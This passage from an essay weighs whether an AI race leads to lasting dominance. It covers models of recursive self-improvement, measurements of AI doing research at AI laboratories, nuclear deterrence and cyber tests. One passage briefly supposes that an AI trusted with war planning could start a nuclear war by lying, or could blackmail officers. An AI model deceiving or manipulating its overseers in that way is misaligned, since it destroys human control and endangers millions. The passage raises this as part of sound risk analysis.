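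In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) similarly tied policy to whether AI is treated as a normal technology. He could understand treating it as normal and exporting powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and restricting what companies may sell. He chose the second, mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

But someone can believe that the competition is gradual and still oppose selling chips to China. Kahl worries that H200s would help Chinese companies spread cheap AI abroad and put it into machines at home, so the United States could lose market share in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip controls a modest measure of a kind that countries often use to protect a lead, though they doubt that the controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by more than a few months.

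Other officials in the same administration talk as if speed were decisive. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". A government can have different reasons for selling chips and for hurrying its armed forces, but a foreign observer would struggle to tell what kind of contest it thinks it is in.

### When AI does the adopting

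All the historical examples involve technologies that needed people to improve them and put them to use. People had to redesign factories for electric motors and train mechanics for steam engines. AI might be able to do both kinds of work itself, so advocates of racing can argue that the comparison fails.

Automating AI research requires hardly any diffusion, because an AI company can automate its own laboratory without winning over customers or waiting for a legislature. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay that also appeared in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted in February 2026 that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. According to the essay, AI capabilities could then accelerate dramatically while most of the public and most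 policymakers barely noticed.

More capable AI might then speed up diffusion itself. A firm that installed electric motors had to retrain its workers and rebuild its workshops, but an AI that could do a remote employee's job might read the firm's manuals, learn its software and fit into the existing routine. If an old firm refused to change, a new one could start with AI doing most of the work. In Ding's account, Britain's advantage was its many people who could adapt machinery. A country with millions of AIs working as engineers could have a similar advantage almost at once.

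Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI progress lie outside the AI. They argue that developers have already used most of what models can learn from the internet, so AI must increasingly learn by doing, and its progress depends on how quickly people adopt it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Even if a model can improve its own code, self-driving cars still need road tests and new drugs still need trials on patients. This argument is strong for medicine and transport, but weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds.

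Some of the limits are also choices. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so their thesis is partly advice to keep those limits in place, which a government that thought it was losing a race might not follow. In 1942 the United States stopped making civilian cars so that factories could build tanks and aircraft, which no car company would have chosen in peacetime. Fear of China could similarly lead the US government to waive safety tests and put AI into the armed forces before anyone would otherwise consider it ready.

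In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that laboratories were close to automating the research cycle, though people were still involved. If they succeed, the first signs will appear inside a few companies, and national productivity figures may look ordinary for some time afterwards. Slow economic growth is therefore good evidence that diffusion is slow, but weak evidence against a coming intelligence explosion.

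## Will AI sharply speed up its own development?

Automating AI research would not by itself make progress explode, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile illustrated. Economic models of research have a threshold like the pile's, and several researchers have tried to work out which side of it AI is on.

### How the returns model works

The simplest model covers only software. It assumes that a company has a fixed number of chips and that AI does all its research. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work each chip can do, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The key number, *r*, is how many times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

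Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. At *r* = 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives:

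| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 28.5 months | about 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | about 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

At *r* = 1.2, the acceleration is gentle at first. The company doubles efficiency about five times in the first two years, compared with four times at a steady pace. If nothing intervened, efficiency would become infinite after 55 months, so the model must fail before then.

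The starting speed matters too. If research becomes eight times faster as soon as AI takes it over, because the AI workforce is so much larger than the human one, ten doublings would take less than five months at *r* = 1.2 and about a year and a half at *r* = 0.8. An intelligence explosion, in the sense of a few years of very fast progress, is therefore possible even if *r* is below 1, but progress would slow over time.

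The model also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. In practice, they may duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers did only 1.7 times as much research, each doubling at *r* = 1.2 would take about 1.05 times as long as the last, so progress would slow.

### What people know about *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast a kind of software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil and colleagues got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argued from evidence of this kind that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. The research organisation Forethought published that paper and a later model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden,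 *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden took 1.2 as their central value for *r* but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible.

Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 60% chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Aschenbrenner's forecast of ten years of algorithmic progress in one year is therefore near the optimistic end of their results. Their percentages depend on input ranges they chose largely by judgement, so they are best read as careful opinion.

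Small errors in the data can change the answer. If efficiency has doubled every ten months and total research every twelve, *r* is 1.2. If total research actually doubled every eight months, because the count missed some of the early growth, *r* is 0.8. Nobody has a good count of the people who have worked on language models, let alone of how much each contributed. Researchers also had more computing power every year, so it's hard to tell from past data how much of the progress came from their ideas rather than from bigger experiments.

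Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the Forethought model describes an explosion of AI labour, in which efficiency gains give a company ever more copies of a researcher who is no cleverer than before. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even unlimited labour might not produce AI that excels at work whose quality nobody knows how to score.

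### Experiments, people and factories

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and this takes chips. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same chips as before might have a very long queue for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, or their elasticity of substitution. For illustration, give research labour and computing power equal weight and hold computing power fixed. Research then speeds up as follows:

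| Elasticity | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.8 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | no limit |

The last three rows are similar with four times the labour but differ greatly with a hundred times. A laboratory could therefore see AI speed up its research considerably without learning whether the speed-up will reach a limit.

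Eth and Davidson thought AI might find ways around both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. It might, for instance, improve a finished model without retraining it, or test ideas on small models. But some algorithms show their value only in very large training runs, so a company can't discover them cheaply.

Tasks that resist automation set another limit. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, AI would have to take over 99% of the work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The remaining people may also become more productive, which would raise the limit, but someone has to find and fix the delays.

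AI can design a chip quickly, but making it is the slowest part of AI development because a company still has to build the factory, install the machines and test the output. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop in software from one in chip technology and one that also covers chip production. They think the loops involving hardware might start more gradually but could eventually become very fast, even if software progress had stalled. The race argument depends mainly on the software loop, because a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas one that needed factories and many suppliers would spread power more widely.

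### The time it takes to go round the loop

The returns model represents improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design, train and test each new system before it can help develop the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it largely determines how explosive the process can be.

He starts from an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Researchers who are themselves AIs double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. After four years, they have made infinitely many improvements. This happens only because each doubling takes less time than the last, with no minimum.

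Ord proves more generally that capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If each generation took at least a month, an AI could complete at most twelve in a year, and its capability would still be finite however large each gain was. Bostrom's equation, in which capability becomes infinite at month 18, sets no minimum generation time.

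Ord expects a minimum generation time because some kinds of improvement take much longer than others. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, but those tools soon reach their limit unless the model itself changes. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, takes months. Replacing the machines that print advanced chips could take decades.

He therefore finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. It starts at its human-driven rate, then speeds up as AI takes over and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth continues at a fast but steady rate until the AI approaches some limit on capability and levels off. In Bostrom's terms, the ratio between a leader and a follower on the same path would grow while the leader's growth rate was rising and the follower's was not. The ratio would stop growing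 once both had reached the fast, steady phase.

Ord notes that progress at a constant ten times the human rate would still bring a decade's worth every year, with many of the same dangers. His result is evidence against a literal singularity, but much weaker evidence against a few very disruptive years.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader argument against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs much better evidence than Good, Bostrom or the philosopher David Chalmers provided. He points to bottlenecks and physical limits, and argues that good ideas get harder to find and that enormous growth in computing power has not brought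 matching growth in intelligence.

He can cite Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, for the point about ideas. By the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, which gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. Progress can therefore still accelerate when ideas get much harder to find, if the number of researchers grows as fast as their results do. Chipmakers also spent more and more on factories, so research doesn't account for all of the increase in density.

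The claim about intelligence is hard to assess because the rate of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of rating points each year while computers grew exponentially faster, which looks like diminishing returns. But Ord observes that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one, which weakens Thorstad's objection but also leaves the phrase "orders of magnitude more intelligent" without a clear meaning.

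Thorstad's demand for evidence was fair when he made it, because the argument then rested mostly on analogies and simple equations. AI companies now have records of AI doing their research.

### How much research AI already does

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

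METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and suggests thinking of the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer. Someone who has worked on a project for years would often be much faster. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do three days of an experienced researcher's work.

Ord's deeper objection is that a time horizon resembles an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. If a model has to get every step of a task right, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 138 steps at 99.5%. Halving a small error rate doubles the horizon. A model that never made a mistake on these tasks would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely intelligent, or even as good as a person at choosing a research topic.

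METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, said this did not surprise him.

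OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company succeed, without help, at the research tasks they are given. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code that serves models to users.

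Raising the success rate from 23% to 46% may more than double the benefit. In an invented example, each task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. At 23% success, delegating makes the person about 7% faster. At 46% it makes them about 40% faster, and at 92% about four times as fast. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so these figures don't measure what share of all research the agents could do.

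The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Every agent needs chips that could otherwise run an experiment, so using more agents leaves less computing power for testing their ideas.

The fullest public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says that human review of code has become a new bottleneck.

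Claude is strongest where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 the best average result was about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic warns that real training runs would speed up far less, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

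In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing power. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

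Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results don't show that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers made mistakes. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' steps were preferred only about 20% of the time.

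### How much faster progress has become

These measurements show that AI is taking over research tasks quickly, which supports step 1 of the argument. Step 2 concerns the overall pace of progress, which is harder to measure.

People give widely varying estimates of how much AI helps them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt even the smaller figure. An experiment would be better, but when METR (2026) tried to compare developers with and without AI, so many refused to work without it that the results became unreliable.

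METR (2026) made a rough calculation from Anthropic's code figures, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code is as good as the old. In one standard economic model, eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The gain is smaller if much of the extra code is padding or low-priority tidying. Even a correct figure for each researcher would not show how fast AI research progresses, because it leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments.

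METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure overall progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

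The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. An index has no natural scale, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a different way of assigning points could give a different answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures of its own, but notes that these measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest.

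METR found more persuasive evidence inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of it, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He adds that the doubling came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

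Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links. First, better models have added more research labour than he expected. Second, that labour has sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power, which is evidence against the view of economists who expected a shortage to slow research immediately. Third, a given amount of research seems to yield slightly more progress than he had thought. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later, and says the outcome "could go either way".

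The table of elasticities supports his caution. If AI has quadrupled research labour, as Anthropic's staff estimated, an elasticity of 0.25 implies a speed-up of only 1.25 times, which is just outside the range METR thought likely. Elasticities of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 imply speed-ups of 1.6, 1.8 and 2 times, and METR's estimate is far too rough to distinguish between them. Yet Anthropic would already be close to the maximum speed-up if the elasticity were 0.5, while there would be no maximum if it were 1.

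### The measurement that would decide it

The most informative test would be to measure how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes when computing power is fixed and AI does nearly all the research. If the doubling time fell from 6 months to 5.3 and then 4.8, *r* would be about 1.2. If it rose from 6 months to 7.1 and then 8.5, *r* would be about 0.8. No company can run the full test yet, because people still do part of the research. A laboratory could already run a partial test by giving some research teams many more AI agents and others more chips, and comparing their progress.

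Even the full test couldn't prove that growth will explode or that it won't. Ord shows that no measurements over a finite period can, since the returns may change later. He therefore wants regulators to consider making companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times were falling steadily and nobody could see what would stop the decline, a government would have reason to expect further acceleration. The tests of progress would also have to include work that computers can't mark, such as choosing a research direction. Otherwise, a company might record an explosion in programming ability alone.

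The companies hold most of the data the public would need to judge whether an intelligence explosion had begun. They have a reason to keep it private, because a rival could learn from it how to start one.

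## Would a lead give one country lasting dominance?

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster, so that a six-month lead becomes five years' worth of technology. To dominate its rivals, the leading country would still have to turn that technology into power over them (step 4) and then stop them from catching up (step 5). China is the hardest case for the United States because it has nuclear weapons that can destroy American cities, which makes it dangerous to attack however good the American armed forces are.

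### Finding every weapon

The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and Washington has failed to make it give them up. Faster economic growth in America would not change that. To escape a rival's deterrent, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

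Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons would mean finding its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles and hitting them all at about the same time. If, for example, the rival had 300 weapons and an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5%, and on average three would survive. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to miss no more than about one weapon in 30,000.

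That calculation assumes that each miss is independent. But a single flaw in the sensors could hide dozens of launchers, and sensors without flaws might find them all. The odds therefore depend mostly on whether the method works, and Fearon points out that nobody could test it realistically before the war.

The rival would also respond. With nine decoys for every launcher, the attacker in the example would have to hit 3,000 targets or learn to tell launchers from decoys. Commanders could choose hiding places at random, so that no AI could predict them from past habits. If better sensors made the oceans transparent, China could move missile submarines into Qinghai Lake, far inland. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence have already contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. He acknowledges that some of these measures would preserve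 deterrence but make accidents and panics more likely.

### Stopping missiles in flight

A missile shield has to be almost perfect, because if a rival launches 200 warheads and the shield stops 95% of them, ten get through. Aschenbrenner hopes that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile, which might raise the share stopped. But the rival could switch to missiles that change course unpredictably, or add decoys that cost far less than the interceptors they use up.

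The lagging country could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices when criminals smuggle in so many drugs, and he notes that Ukraine sneaked drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, since traffickers can tolerate losing many shipments and AI might search cargo much better than customs officers do. Still, the defender would have to catch every bomb, and it could not know how many it had missed.

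### Attacking the command system

A cyberattack could avoid the need to hit hundreds of separate targets, because disabling one command system might stop every missile that depends on it. Fearon thinks a careful state could prevent this by keeping its nuclear systems off other networks, checking orders against printed tables of random codes, and programming missiles so that they need no contact after launch. Even a successful attack on communications would probably have only temporary effects, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored control.

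These defences protect machines better than people. Fearon says he is "not sure what could be done" if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers who run the system. He also accepts that a country able to disable an enemy's military networks while protecting its own could fight much better with conventional weapons, at least for a while.

Such an advantage could decide a war over Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. A leading country might also be able to coerce most other governments, since few have a nuclear deterrent of their own. Step 4 is therefore more plausible if it means dominating some countries than if it means dominating China. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders even in wars against weaker countries, because attacking troops have to cross open ground in view of better sensors. He also expects delays between having an idea for a weapon and using it, because factories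 have to make it and soldiers or robots have to practise with it.

### Can anyone judge the limits in advance?

Rendall and colleagues reply that people who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla might imagine a stronger animal but not a rifle. Fearon's countermeasures deal with the attacks he can think of, but a much more intelligent attacker might use a different one.

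Fearon anticipates this. He argues that if AI is assumed to have any power that physics allows, no policy could protect against it, and racing to acquire it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with it. Some of his limits also depend on missing information, which intelligence alone can't supply. For example, no AI can know the result of a coin toss it can't observe. Edward Geist, whose book Fearon cites, goes further and argues that no possible computer could combine all the sensor data for a disarming strike. That claim is harder to accept, because planning the shortest delivery route is also intractable in general, yet delivery companies find good routes every day.

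The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it doesn't show that deterrence would fail. A government would need to know that deterrence would fail before it attacked. A president would have to risk several cities on an AI's assurance that an untested plan would work. An AI that had been right about everything else might earn that much trust, but it could then start a nuclear war by lying. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues think the more important question is whether humans would still be in control.

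### What AI can already break into

The evidence about cyberattacks is much better than the evidence about finding submarines. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December, describes a test on a simulated company network. The designers gave it stronger security than an earlier simulation and did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models, made by OpenAI, broke in on every completed run without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

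In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models available in July, never solved the harder simulation. A country five months behind could therefore have a model that never completes a task the leader's model completes every time. This supports step 3, at least for tasks with a clear line between success and failure.

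The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9 explains. Earlier simulations by AISI began with the attacker already inside the network and had no penalty for setting off alarms. Results on real software and hardware were less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

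After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That is sensible advice for a power company or a port, but a nuclear command system should be much harder to reach than a company's network, and attackers would have no copy to practise on. They would have to disable every important part at once and keep it disabled. They would also risk a nuclear reply if an attack on China's nuclear forces failed, whereas the institute loses only some computing time when a test run fails.

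### How many months China is behind

In 2026, estimates of the American lead ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 in April and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public American models in tests of front-end coding, building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

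Kimi K3 did less well in broader comparisons. TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind and probably six, and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practical use. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest American models at hacking. UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025 (both figures are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might widen the gap to nine months.

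Estimates of the US lead differ partly because they measure different things. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3%, which would be a lead of three months if the best scores rise by 1% a month, or six months if they rise by 0.5%. Overall, four to nine months looks like the most reasonable range, with a smaller gap in everyday programming. All these tests compare released models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself is further ahead than they show.

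A lead of the same number of months also represents more progress than it used to. TheZvi observes that the gap has shrunk but that "the months are denser now". If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a company six months behind Anthropic has to make up about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year.

### How a lead leaks away

The fastest way to catch up is to steal the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, a model of that size would fit on a single large hard drive, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in about six hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take 26 days, giving security staff more time to notice.

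A rival that steals the leader's model gets only the current version and still needs enough chips to run it. If the leader's models then improve ten times faster than before, the stolen one will soon be out of date unless the rival can use it to speed up its own research too. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. That is most likely if the rival can steal repeatedly, or if it steals the first model able to automate research.

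Distillation is easier than theft but copies less. TheZvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggests this may explain its weaker results at hacking. This may be because American companies train their public models to refuse requests for serious cyberattacks, so the answers rivals collect contain little of that skill. A leader could therefore sell a useful model around the world without giving away its most dangerous abilities.

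Companies also give away ideas by publishing them. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launching it, which would let American companies study the model too. A government that believed it was in a decisive race could ban publication and keep the country's best models off the market, though its companies would lose a lot of money.

Secrecy can't stop rivals from making the same discovery themselves. The United States first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955. Spies had greatly helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but Soviet physicists seem to have worked out the two-stage design largely on their own. Similarly, even if an AI project kept its methods from leaking, a rival might find them independently a few years later, or a few months later if the rival also had AI doing its research.

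### The window for using a lead

If AI progress levels off, a rival six months behind will reach the same level six months later. Suppose the leader's research speeds up tenfold for a year, so that it does ten years' worth of research at the old pace, and progress then levels off. The follower does the same six months later.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap, in research at the old pace |
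|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months |
| 6 | 5 years |
| 12 | 5 years |
| 15 | 2.5 years |
| 18 | none |

The lead is at least four years' worth of research for only about eight and a half months. If progress never levelled off, the lead would stay at five years' worth for as long as both countries kept up the same pace.

The safety a lead provides also depends on how long weapons take to build. Suppose the leader's AI designs a missile shield that takes 12 months to build. Six months after the leader's design, the follower's AI designs a weapon that can get through the shield and takes eight months to build. The weapon is ready in month 14, so the shield gives the leader two months of safety. In general, the period of safety equals the lead, plus the follower's building time, minus the leader's.

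Many of Fearon's countermeasures don't need advanced AI. If China sees the shield coming and immediately starts making ordinary decoys, and these also take eight months, they will be ready four months before the shield. In that case, the American lead in AI makes no difference. The lead would matter more if China failed to notice the project, or if American robots could build the shield in a few weeks. Fearon says, about conventional forces, that time to adapt would help the defender.

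### What a government would do in the window

To make its dominance last, the United States would have to stop China from ever building a similar system. Sabotage could delay the Chinese project, but to keep China from finishing, it would have to set the project back by a month every month, indefinitely. Otherwise, China would have to accept permanent control over what its data centres do, or the United States would have to impose it.

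China might accept a generous offer, like the deal Aschenbrenner proposes. But if it expects to catch up in three months, it has little reason to give up that chance unless it thinks the United States will use force before then. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that the United States could either frighten China into accepting its rules or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

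Nuclear powers are hard to intimidate. Fearon compares a crisis between two of them to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may accept more risk and win, even if its army is weaker. Chinese leaders would care a great deal if they faced permanent subordination. American threats would probably work only if China believed that the United States could disarm it, but that belief would also tempt China to use its weapons before losing them.

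American leaders might be able to strike and still decide not to. To strike, they would have to agree within months that their advantage was real and temporary, and then attack a country that had not attacked them. Fearon doubts that many leaders would ever see enough to gain from a deliberate first strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack first.

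The United States could also try to outgrow China peacefully. If both economies doubled every six months and the American boom started six months earlier, the American economy would double in size relative to China's and keep that gain while the booms lasted. This would bring wealth and influence, and perhaps control of scarce resources that a latecomer couldn't get back. But China would keep its nuclear weapons, and it would catch up if both economies levelled off at the same size.

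### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, far longer than its present lead in AI. During that time, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift and sent bombers to Britain as a warning, though they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

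The United States held back partly because its atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender. The mathematician John von Neumann and a few others favoured a preventive war anyway, but President Truman did not want one.

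American officials also misjudged how long they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, using a design close to the American one, and historians often estimate that spying had saved them a year or two. A country leading in AI could make the same mistake, since it would have to guess what its rival had stolen and how quickly that rival was learning.

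The comparison is weaker in other ways. Unlike atomic bombs, AI might help design better versions of itself, widening its owner's lead while the owner was still deciding what to do. A company with one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the leader might not spend years with only the equivalent of nine bombs. AI might also offer ways to disable an enemy's forces without killing millions of people, and a president who would never bomb Moscow might agree to that.

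Dominance is harder to achieve now than in 1948. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, and the United States still did not try to disarm it. China has several hundred warheads, so an American president would be taking a much greater risk in trying to disarm it, and would have much less time to decide.

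## Is China racing to superintelligence?

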